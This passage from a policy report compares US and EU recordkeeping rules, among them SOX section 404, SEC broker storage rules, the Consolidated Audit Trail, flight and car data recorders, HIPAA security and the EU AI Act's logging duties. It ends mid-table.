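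In 2003 the SEC estimated that management's report would cost $1.24 billion a year, or about $91,000 per company. Wannisky reported these figures to Congress on behalf of its audit office, the GAO. The SEC assumed that each company would need 278 hours of staff time at $200 an hour and about $35,000 of outside help. It acknowledged that it had little data and expected many companies to spend more in the first year. The estimate did not include the cost of the auditor's attestation.

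The attestation turned out to be expensive. In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act had created to supervise auditors, issued Auditing Standard No. 2. Each year, auditors had to trace at least one transaction of every major type through the company's systems, test controls over a large portion of its operations, and obtain most of the evidence themselves instead of relying on the company's internal auditors. They also had to give an opinion on how well management had assessed the company's controls. The SEC had not given management comparable instructions, so many companies followed the auditors' standard and documented whatever they thought an auditor might ask for. Quality managers had reacted to Part 11 in much the same way.

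In a survey by SEC economists (2009), companies that needed an attestation reported spending an average of about $2.9 million a year before the SEC and the oversight board changed the requirements in 2007. That is roughly 32 times the SEC's 2003 estimate, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The survey average includes audit fees and comes from larger companies, while the SEC had spread its estimate over more than 13,000 companies of all sizes. Even so, the SEC's published cost for section 404 left out the auditor's attestation, one of the section's two main parts.

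In 2007, the oversight board replaced its standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which had auditors start from the places where a serious misstatement could arise and do less work elsewhere. Auditors could use what they had learned in earlier years and rely more on other people's testing, and they no longer had to give a separate opinion on management's assessment. The SEC published guidance for management at the same time. Its *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) provided that a company following the guidance would satisfy the rule, which is the kind of assurance companies had wanted from the FDA.

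At a retailer with 300 shops, an auditor following the 2004 standard might test cash handling in dozens of them, although no single shop could distort the company's accounts. The 2007 standard lets the auditor concentrate on how the head office values unsold stock, where one bad assumption could overstate profits by millions. The average compliance cost in the SEC's survey fell by about a fifth, to $2.3 million, in the first year after the changes. Some of that drop probably came from experience, since companies had already paid to document their controls.

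Large companies still need an attestation, but small ones do not. The SEC postponed the small companies' deadline several times. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2007), which represents small firms within the federal government, welcomed the proposed new standard as an effort to make the requirements cheaper for them. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Their managers must still report on internal control, but nobody outside the company has to check the report.

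This exemption is the most doubted part of the correction. The GAO found that exempt companies had generally corrected previously published accounts at a higher rate than companies with an attestation, although small companies differ from large ones in many other ways. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommends that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained an attestation. In 2020 the SEC added a checkbox for this to the cover of the annual report, in the same amendments that extended the exemption to more companies with low revenue.

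### Broker records that nobody could rewrite

SEC Rule 17a-4 lists the records that securities brokers must keep, such as order tickets, account ledgers and business correspondence, usually for three or six years. In 1997, the year the FDA issued Part 11, the SEC amended the rule to allow electronic storage if nobody could rewrite or erase the records. The industry calls this format WORM, for "write once, read many". Gary Gensler's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, from 2022, when he chaired the SEC, compares it to burning a CD.

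The SEC was worried about the same weakness in databases as the FDA, but it required a copy that nobody could change, whereas Part 11 required an audit trail of changes. An unalterable copy is simpler to inspect and harder to tamper with, but it doesn't suit a working database. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that many brokers run their business on systems they update constantly. A customer's balance changes with every trade, so the broker has to export copies to a separate archive.

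The burden of this rule is harder to express in dollars than that of Part 11 or section 404, because it came mostly from keeping duplicate records. Davis Polk (2022) reports that brokers had long seen little benefit in WORM records. The rule had also required them to employ an outside party able to download the records for regulators. According to the National Law Review, the text still referred to microfilm, microfiche and optical disks until 2022. In 2003 the SEC said that software that blocked overwriting for the retention period would also comply, so firms could stop buying special disks, but they still needed the second copy.

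In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to reduce this duplication, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022) describes. A broker may now use any system that can recreate the original record after someone alters or deletes it, which in practice means keeping an audit trail. Firms can still use WORM storage, according to an SEC guide for small firms, so no one had to replace a compliant system. Brokers that wanted the alternative had six months to adapt.

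The SEC thus eased its rule for brokers by offering almost the same control that drug companies had complained about, the audit trail. By 2022, however, audit trails were common in business software, and the SEC made them optional.

The SEC also clarified the scope of the audit trail. Brokers must keep a daily record of the securities they hold for customers and owe to others. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the audit trail covers that daily record but not every update during the day. Drug companies had needed similar clarification about temporary data under Part 11.

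The amendment did not remove the duty to keep records, which the SEC enforced heavily. In September 2022, a few weeks before the amendment, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the agency more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. When it announced the amendment, the SEC said brokers must also give regulators electronic records in a reasonably usable format. The main loss of protection is theoretical. An audit trail reveals a deletion only if the person who deleted the record could not also alter the trail, whereas a WORM copy does not depend on the honesty of the firm's administrators.

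### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. The SEC needed months to work out what had happened, according to Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The SEC could ask brokers for lists of completed trades, and different markets kept their own audit trails, but combining these sources was slow and prone to error.

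In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers report every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and listed options by 8 a.m. the next day. The system then links the reports, and the linked data must be ready by the sixth day. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, where that part is cancelled, regulators can follow both parts from beginning to end.

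When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the CAT would cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build. By the end of 2022 the exchanges had spent $518 million and the system was not finished, according to Brasher (2025) in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling. The estimate for annual running costs was about $55.8 million, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

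Much of the overrun in running costs came from data volume. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The CAT received 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the plan. A large part of the growth came from options, where market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, revise their prices automatically. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

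If the two counts measure roughly the same thing, the cost per record was lower than planned. The 2016 figures imply about $3.80 per million records. In 2023 the CAT cost nearly $200 million to run and took in 116 trillion events, or about $1.70 per million. Like the FDA in 1997, the SEC had mainly misjudged quantity. A cheaper database alone would not have solved the problem, because the rule required the system to take in however many events the market produced.

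Costs were harder to control because of how the exchanges and brokers shared them. The exchanges and FINRA had votes on the committee that ran the CAT, while the brokers could only advise. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that split the cost between them but allowed the exchanges to pass their whole share on to brokers. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that this weakened the exchanges' incentive to keep costs down. A brokers' association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan in court.

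On 25 July 2025 the appeals court set the plan aside. Brasher gave two reasons. The SEC had said that both groups must pay but had let one group avoid paying, without explaining the change. It had also relied on its 2016 economic analysis when it already knew the real costs. The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful. The SEC approved a revised plan in March 2026, and the same two parties challenged it too. On 14 July 2026, in *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, the Eleventh Circuit declined to suspend the new plan while it hears the case.

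Meanwhile the SEC was shrinking the system in stages:

| Date | What the SEC allowed |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | No collection of individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth or account numbers |
| December 2024 | Less processing and cheaper storage for options market makers' quotes |
| February 2025 | No collection of US individuals' names, addresses or years of birth |
| September 2025 | Looser deadlines for linking orders, less reprocessing of late reports, reduced storage |
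| January 2026 | Removal of remaining customer data, including data already collected |
| March 2026 | Shorter retention, fewer processing and reporting duties, and limits on little-used functions |

InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* puts the savings from the September 2025 changes at $20 million to $27 million and quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that costs had "ballooned beyond belief". The SEC (2026) expected the March 2026 package to save at least $50 million a year against the 2025 budget. The approved 2026 budget was about $156 million, 37 percent below the original 2025 figure but still almost three times the 2016 estimate.

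On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The CAT would continue under the proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run it with money from Congress, and that exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the agency. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Earlier in 2026, Atkins said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to FTF News.

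SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, supports the proposal. Its members may still pay for the CAT, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which pass them on to brokers, who pass them on to customers. Under the proposal, though, Congress would decide how much the CAT may spend.

Better Markets argues that the earlier cuts have already gone too far. It cites three cases in which the SEC credited CAT data, including a $47 million scheme in which a trader bought and sold ahead of a large asset manager's orders. In the most telling case, a smaller one, Zachary Stevenson made more than $380,000, according to the SEC, by placing orders he did not intend to carry out, waiting for the price to move, and then cancelling them. The SEC's older system of requests to brokers covers only completed trades, not cancelled orders. FINRA's previous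 audit trail included order data, but FINRA shut it down in 2021 because the CAT had replaced it.

The group also objects that the SEC now allows the CAT to delete data older than three years, although the government generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case. An investigator who learns of a manipulation more than three years later may therefore find no record of the orders. Removing names is less serious, because regulators can still follow one customer's trading through a coded identifier and ask the broker who it is. This takes longer, but it leaves less personal data in one place for a hacker to steal.

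The group's argument about cost is weaker. The group multiplies the 202 securities and investment fraud cases that federal courts sentenced in 2025 by the median loss and gets more than $750 million, three times the CAT's original 2025 budget. But that total includes frauds that records of share orders would not reveal, and the group does not estimate how much the CAT prevented.

### A food rule postponed before it took effect

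The FDA also had trouble with its food traceability rule, issued in November 2022. Companies that make, process, pack or hold certain foods, such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and shell eggs, must record specified details, including a lot code, at set points as the food moves from farm to shop. If the FDA asks for the records during a food poisoning outbreak, the company generally has 24 hours to supply them. Companies were due to comply by 20 January 2026. In 2025 the FDA proposed to move the date to 20 July 2028, and Congress directed it not to enforce the rule before then. The agency did not propose to weaken the requirements. It explained that even companies that were ready depended on suppliers and customers that were not, because a shop cannot record a lot code that its supplier never sent. By contrast, a drug maker could bring its own laboratory into line with Part 11 without waiting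 for anyone else. The delay means investigators must trace contaminated food for another two and a half years using the patchier records that companies already keep.

### The causes compared

| Rule | Fixed technology | Unclear scope | Uniform depth | Underestimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11 | Partly: audit trails that few systems could produce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 404 | No | Partly: no guidance for management until 2007 | Yes | Yes: the estimate omitted the auditor |
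| Rule 17a-4 | Yes | Little | Yes: the same storage for every electronic record | Harder to judge |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | No | No: detailed specifications | Largely: every quote received similar processing until 2024 | Yes, by several times |
| Food traceability | No | Little | No: only listed foods | The main problem was readiness |

The most visible feature these rules share is an underestimated cost, which is partly a result of their other common features. The FDA could not count the systems that Part 11 covered because it had not settled the rule's scope. The SEC counted only half of the work under section 404. For the CAT, it had a clear scope and a detailed plan but was still wrong by a factor of ten on volume, so these do not guarantee a reliable estimate. The more useful safeguard may be a duty to revise the estimate, which the appeals court in effect imposed in 2025. The FDA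 had revised only its estimate of paperwork hours.

Rules that required a specific technology were the easiest to fix. The SEC could describe the purpose of WORM storage in one sentence and let brokers achieve it another way, although the change took 25 years. Rules that required the same rigor for every control were harder to fix, because someone had to decide which controls mattered less. The 2007 audit standard gave that decision to auditors, and the SEC's guidance gave companies some protection if they followed it. Under the FDA's 2003 policy, companies made the decision themselves and could not be sure that an inspector would agree.

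Both of those SEC corrections improved the rules, since they kept the duty and removed work that served little purpose. Critics have focused on corrections that excused whole classes of companies or removed whole classes of records: the small companies exempted from attestation, the data that the CAT may delete after three years, and the audit trails that the FDA stopped requiring under Part 11. Some of these are harder to reverse than others. If the exemption for small companies proves to be a mistake, Congress can require attestations in future years, but the SEC cannot restore order data that the CAT has deleted unless the exchanges and brokers happen to have kept copies.

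## Recordkeeping rules that lasted: flight recorders, car data recorders and health data security

Three other US recordkeeping rules have stayed in force without being scaled back as the FDA's was. They cover flight data recorders in airliners, event data recorders in cars, and the security of electronic health data. Regulators have amended or tried to amend all three, mostly to require more data or stronger controls. But each rule had drawbacks, and the flight recorder rule failed twice before it lasted.

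### Two failed flight recorder rules

A flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude and speed in a crash-resistant case so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, ordered them to carry recorders. Because no suitable device was available in wartime, the board postponed the deadline three times and repealed the requirement in 1944 (Grossi, 2006, *Aviation Recorder Overview*).

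The board tried again in September 1947. *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947) stated that recorders were now available and gave airlines until 30 June 1948 to install one that recorded altitude and vertical acceleration. The board repealed that rule too, on the day of the deadline. The Civil Aeronautics Board's repeal notice, *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operation* (1948), explains that there were too few recorders and that nobody knew how dependable they were. The airlines' trade association agreed to test the available models in service, and the board planned to set a new date afterwards.

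The rule that lasted came in 1957, after regulators and industry had studied the technology for nine years. By July 1958, airliners over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet had to carry a crash-protected recorder of altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Airlines could buy a device that recorded these readings, but the data were poor. The early machines scratched them onto metal foil that moved so slowly that a whole accident might take up a tenth of an inch, and investigators had to read it through a microscope.

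### A fixed list with dates for older aircraft

The 1957 list changed little for 30 years. A 1972 amendment added measurements only for aircraft types certified after September 1969, so an airline could buy a new Boeing 737, whose type was certified earlier, and still record only what the 1957 rule required. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, repeatedly asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require more. The FAA usually refused, citing cost, until several prominent accidents led it to expand the list in 1987 and 1988.

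United flight 585 crashed near Colorado Springs in March 1991 and USAir flight 427 near Pittsburgh in September 1994, apparently after the rudder swung fully to one side without a command from the pilots. Both airplanes were Boeing 737s with the recorders that the rules required, but these did not capture the rudder's position. In a later rule in the Federal Register (2008), the FAA wrote that without such data neither it nor the NTSB could definitively identify the causes of these crashes or of seven later incidents. The NTSB did not issue its final report on the USAir crash until March 1999.

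The FAA responded with the *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), which took effect on 18 August 1997, two days before Part 11. The rule requires recorders to store up to 88 measurements, called parameters, depending on the airplane's manufacture date. It sets the range, accuracy and sampling rate for each.

| Airplane built | Parameters | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 October 1991 | 17 to 22, depending on equipment | First heavy maintenance check after 18 August 1999, and no later than 20 August 2001 |
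| After 11 October 1991 | 34 | The same |
| After 18 August 2000 | 57 | When built |
| After 19 August 2002 | 88 | When built |

An airline could compare an airplane with this list and see what was missing, while a company subject to Part 11 first had to decide which of its files were records.

The FAA estimated that upgrading existing airplanes would cost $316.3 million over four years, after discounting. It based the estimate on a survey of airlines. A working group of manufacturers, airlines and pilots designed the survey, and the NTSB was invited to advise. The estimate included lost revenue while airplanes were out of service, which was more than a fifth of the cost for jets. The airlines' association broadly agreed with the FAA's data but thought the total was too low because it left out some items. The FDA had published no comparable figure for Part 11.

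The schedule also affected the cost. The NTSB wanted airlines to finish within two years, which the FAA calculated would add up to $170.6 million. A four-year schedule let airlines do the work during heavy maintenance, when their airplanes would be in a suitable workshop anyway. The FAA also exempted some old types and rejected the NTSB's request to fit older airplanes with a $50,000 unit that collects signals from the sensors.

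The benefits were harder to estimate. The FAA thought better data might prevent one or two accidents over 20 years and save up to 143 lives. At 143 lives, the cost comes to about $2.2 million per life. A recorder cannot prevent the crash it records, so the benefit depends on investigators finding a fault and someone fixing it.

Airlines did not have to store the data for long. The recorder overwrites its contents after 25 hours, and the NTSB downloads them if there is an accident. The FAA therefore counted no annual recordkeeping burden, although it did count equipment and maintenance costs.

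### Corrections with the investigators' agreement

The detailed list contained mistakes. Airbus had told the FAA before the final rule that some of its airplanes recorded certain parameters slightly differently, but the agency did not fully address the comment. It later added footnotes for those models. In May 2001, less than three months before the deadline, Boeing reported a similar problem with three models. One difference was equivalent to 9/10,000 of an inch of movement at the edge of a control surface. Boeing estimated that modifying the 534 affected airplanes would cost $38 million and take up to three years.

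On 15 August 2001, five days before the deadline, the FAA suspended the disputed requirements for two years. It then amended the list permanently in its *Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2003). The NTSB accepted most of the changes but opposed a general relaxation of the vertical acceleration requirement, so the FAA limited that change to the Boeing 717.

The suspension covered only specified measurements and ended on 18 August 2003, when the amended rule replaced it, whereas the FDA's enforcement discretion for Part 11 is still in place.

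The 88 parameters also left out data that investigators later needed on the 737's yaw damper, a device that moves the rudder automatically. In 1999 the NTSB asked for these measurements and the FAA proposed to require them. While the proposal was pending, Boeing redesigned the rudder system and the FAA ordered airlines to install the new version by November 2008. Adding the measurements to older 737s would have cost an average of $160,000 to $425,000 per airplane. In December 2008 the FAA therefore required them only for 737s built after 18 August 2000, which already recorded them.

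That decision was reasonable by then. According to the airlines' association, the world's 737s had flown about 74 million hours since 1999 without a reported rudder control event, compared with nine events in about 57 million hours between 1991 and 1999. But because of the delay, many older 737s flew for nine years without recording the data the NTSB had requested. Because the FAA tried to limit costs, investigators often had to wait for airplanes to be replaced before they could get the data.

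Short retention also caused investigators to lose evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet before climbing away over waiting airplanes. The cockpit voice recorder, a separate device that stores sound, kept only the last two hours, and it had overwritten the approach before airline officials learned how serious the event was. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 with overwritten voice recordings, and at least 14 investigations since then have run into the same problem.

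The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends cockpit voice recording to 25 hours on newly built aircraft, at an extra cost of at most about $5,209 per aircraft. European regulators have required this on large new aircraft since 2021. According to AvioRadar's *FAA Introduces 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the FAA's rule does not cover aircraft already in service because industry estimates suggest that retrofitting costs up to six times as much as factory installation. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *FAA Adopts 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Requirement for New Aircraft* (2026) reports that Congress has separately required airlines to upgrade the existing fleet by 2030.

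AvioRadar also notes that federal law prohibits the FAA from using voice recordings to penalise pilots. This gives crews less reason to resist longer recording. The FDA could not offer drug companies the same protection, because it wanted their records partly as evidence of violations.

### Car recorders: a standard for equipment that makers chose to install

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of information about a car when it crashes. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set a standard for them in Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The standard does not require cars to have recorders, but any recorder a maker installs in a car or light truck must store 15 specified items, including speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. The maker must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available.

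Part 11 was voluntary in a similar sense, but carmakers were better placed to comply than companies with older computer systems. Carmakers had, for their own purposes, been adding recorders to the computers that control airbags, and NHTSA gave them until September 2012 to meet the standard.

In December 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring recorders. It withdrew the proposal in February 2019 because nearly all new light vehicles already had them. The standard evidently did not discourage carmakers from installing recorders, whereas some small device makers had stayed on paper partly to avoid Part 11. But recorders were already spreading before 2006, so the conditional design may have contributed little to their success.

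The drawback was that the data stayed close to what manufacturers were already willing to store. Part 563 called for five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. In a 2015 law, Congress told NHTSA to establish the appropriate period. NHTSA proposed a longer period in *Event Data Recorders* (2022) and adopted it in the final rule, *Event Data Recorders* (2024), which requires 20 seconds with ten readings a second.

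The recorder will therefore store about 200 readings before the crash for each item measured over time, instead of about ten. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and a third of a mile in 20. The longer recording can show whether a driver who braked just before a junction had been speeding well before that.

This was more than existing recorders were designed to do, and the industry objected. NHTSA received petitions from a carmakers' association, an engineering committee and FCA US, the maker of Chrysler and Jeep vehicles. In May 2026 NHTSA replaced the original September 2027 deadline with a four-year phase-in, citing production cycles and technical feasibility (Federal Register, 2026). Manufacturers must equip a quarter of their vehicles in the year starting September 2028. All vehicles must comply from September 2031 (TÜV Rheinland, *USA - Event Data Recorders*,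 a testing company's summary), nearly 16 years after Congress acted.

### Health data: measures that an organisation may replace

The Security Rule protects electronic patient data held by health care providers, insurers and their contractors. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, wrote it under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The department's August 1998 proposal included a long list of mandatory security measures and a standard for electronic signatures. Many commenters considered it too detailed and burdensome, particularly for small practices.

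HHS published the final rule on 20 February 2003, the same day the FDA released its draft narrowing Part 11. It dropped the signature standard and divided the specific measures into "required" and "addressable" ones. Every organisation must implement the required measures. For an addressable measure, it follows these steps:

1. It assesses whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate, considering its size, technical resources, costs and risks.
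2. If so, it implements the measure.
3. If not, it documents the reason and adopts an equivalent alternative, if one is reasonable and appropriate.

Giving each user a unique identifier is required, while encrypting stored data is addressable. A hospital whose staff take laptops home would struggle to justify leaving the laptops unencrypted. A doctor with one desktop computer in a locked office might have a better case for relying on the lock and a password, but would have to document the reasons.

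The rule also requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. Unlike Part 11's audit trail requirement, this requirement does not specify what each entry must contain, and it allows procedures as well as software. The binding HHS rule therefore gave organisations the kind of flexibility that the FDA offered that year only through guidance.

HHS has enforced the Security Rule since it took effect. In June 2026, for example, it announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation (HHS, 2026). This enforcement is only indirect evidence that the flexible design mattered, because HHS abandoned the stricter version before anyone had to comply with it.

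HHS found that many organisations had misread "addressable" as "optional" and skipped security measures, according to Faegre Drinker's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Updates*. In January 2025, HHS proposed to end the distinction between "addressable" and "required" measures and make nearly all of them mandatory (Inside Privacy, *HHS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule*). HHS was also responding to a substantial rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people (Bourque, 2026, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*). Ransomware attacks were becoming more common too, so the rise does not show how many breaches mandatory measures would have prevented.

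The replacement would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" and encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards", but it does not name the sources. Makers of health record software raised this problem in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The open wording would let the requirements keep up with technical advice without a new rulemaking, but organisations would again have to guess which advice an investigator had in mind, and they would have less freedom than before to choose an alternative.

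HHS has postponed the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the HIPAA Journal. The 2003 rule, including its addressable measures, remains in force.

### The design choices

The three rules used several design choices that Part 11 lacked, though each had a cost.

| Design choice | Where regulators used it | Price | Part 11 in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed list of data | Flight and car recorders | The list may omit what an investigator later needs, such as yaw damper data | Covered any electronic record that an FDA rule required |
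| Equipment that already works | Flight recorders from 1957; car recorders | Requirements lag behind what investigators want | Required audit trails that few systems could produce |
| Different duties and dates for older equipment | Flight recorders | Older airplanes record less | No exemption for legacy systems, and five months to comply |
| Short retention | Flight and voice recorders | Recordings can vanish before anyone asks for them | Retention for as long as the underlying rule required, often years |
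| Technical changes reviewed by the main user of the data | Flight recorders | Slow, and the regulator can still reject the user's requests | No single user; several FDA centres had to agree |
| Documented alternatives to a measure | Health data security | Some organisations skip the measure | No choice over whether most controls applied |

### The problem of choosing survivors

These rules were chosen because they lasted, so they are weak evidence about why rules last. A rule that failed might have had the same features. The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail, for instance, had detailed specifications and an obvious user, but clearly listing the data did not limit its cost, because the volume of data kept growing.

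Comparing versions of the same rule is more informative. The flight recorder rules of 1947 and 1957 had the same purpose, applied to the same industry and required only a few measurements. The board repealed the first because it could not count on enough reliable recorders. By the time of the second, airlines could buy suitable ones. Other things also changed in those ten years, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the regulators' own explanations support the view that available equipment mattered. The car recorder standard fits this pattern, since it needed a new timetable when NHTSA asked for more than existing recorders could store.

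Aviation also had advantages that the FDA could not copy. In 1997 the FAA could sort the more than 4,300 airliners with over 30 seats by type and age. A few manufacturers had built most of them, so a solution for one airplane often worked for hundreds. A drug company might have hundreds of different computer systems, some written in-house.

The NTSB also knew it would use the data to find out why an airplane had crashed, so it could judge which differences in measurement were harmless. An FDA inspector looking for falsified results does not know in advance which record someone has changed, so a short, fixed list of required data would work less well, particularly if companies could overwrite everything else.

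The other two rules had fewer of these advantages. Police, insurers, researchers and carmakers all use crash data, so car recorders have no single user like the NTSB. The Security Rule applies to organisations ranging from hospital chains to single-doctor practices, each with its own systems. A rule can therefore last without a small industry or a single user. But the Security Rule lasted by leaving many decisions to the organisations, and HHS now wants to take most of those decisions back.

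## 2021 to 2024: logging and documentation duties in the EU AI Act

Like the US health data rule, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to record what their systems do and leaves much of the detail to them. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) became law three years later. Its logging and documentation duties apply mainly to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

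Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer that buys CV-sorting software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

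### Logs for three purposes

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. According to the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events relevant to:

1. identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
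2. helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
3. helping the deployer monitor the system in use

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Retraining a CV screener on new hiring decisions could be one.

The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, but Article 12 does not specify which events to record, in what format or in how much detail. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide concludes that providers must work these out from their own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Article 12 is therefore an outcome-based rule for most systems.

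The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. For these systems the logs must record at least:

- the date and time when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose the police search a railway station's cameras for a missing child. The log would record when the search ran, which list of missing children it used, the image that produced a match, and which officers checked it. It would not need to include the faces of the thousands of people who passed without a match. This protects their privacy, but it also means that nobody can use the log to find out how often the system failed to recognise someone on the list.

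### Six months of logs

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

Who holds the logs depends on how the deployer runs the system. The provider probably has them if an employer uses a CV screener as an online service, but the employer has them if it installs the screener on its own computers. In many cases each will hold part of the record, so the provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

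Six months may be too short a time to keep hiring logs. A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until much later, perhaps after comparing experiences with other applicants. A provider that takes the system's purpose seriously would keep the logs longer, but six months is the only period the text specifies, and data protection law gives companies a reason to delete personal data as soon as they can.

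### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. Authorities must be able to use it to check whether the system complies. Annex IV lists nine things the documentation must contain.

| Point | Required content | What a CV screener's file might include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, versions, links to other software and hardware, user interface, instructions | Ranks applicants for office jobs; sold as an online service |
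| 2. Development | Design choices, components from other companies, training data and its origin, labelling, human oversight, planned changes, signed test reports, cybersecurity | Trained on past hiring decisions; tests comparing the scores of men and women |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended results | Less accurate for people with long career breaks |
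| 4. Performance measures | Why the chosen measures suit the system | Why agreement with recruiters is a good measure, given that recruiters can be biased |
| 5. Risk management | The provider's process for finding and reducing risks | Risk that the system rejects qualified applicants with foreign diplomas |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Retrained in March; shortlist threshold lowered in June |
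| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The logging standard, once it exists |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the provider's formal statement that the system complies | The signed declaration |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will evaluate performance in use | Monthly comparison of rejection rates |

The second point is the most demanding. A provider has to explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned its training data, and these details are much easier to record during the work than to reconstruct afterwards. Small companies may supply the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design.

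Under Article 18, the provider must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on the market, which is 20 times the minimum period for logs. An investigator in the fifth year could therefore read how the provider tested the system but might find no record of what the system did in its first year.

### General-purpose models

The Act has a separate documentation duty for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that the duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

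Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep a file on each model that the authorities can request. The file covers the model's architecture and size, its training process and data, the computing power used, and its known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing. Providers must give a shorter set of information to companies that build on their models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless the models pose systemic risks.

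The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns this list into a form. The form specifies whether each item should go to the Commission's AI Office, the national authorities or the companies building on the model. Authorities get a fairly precise count of the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the companies get only a broad range. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years.

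A form is easier to comply with than a general duty because a company can tell when it has finished. But the form describes the model and not its use, so it would not include a conversation in which a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice. The logging requirement in Article 12 applies only if someone uses the model in a high-risk system, such as a CV screener built on a language model.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

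The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) marks the amendments that Parliament made to the Commission's text. The main changes to the recordkeeping duties were these:

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
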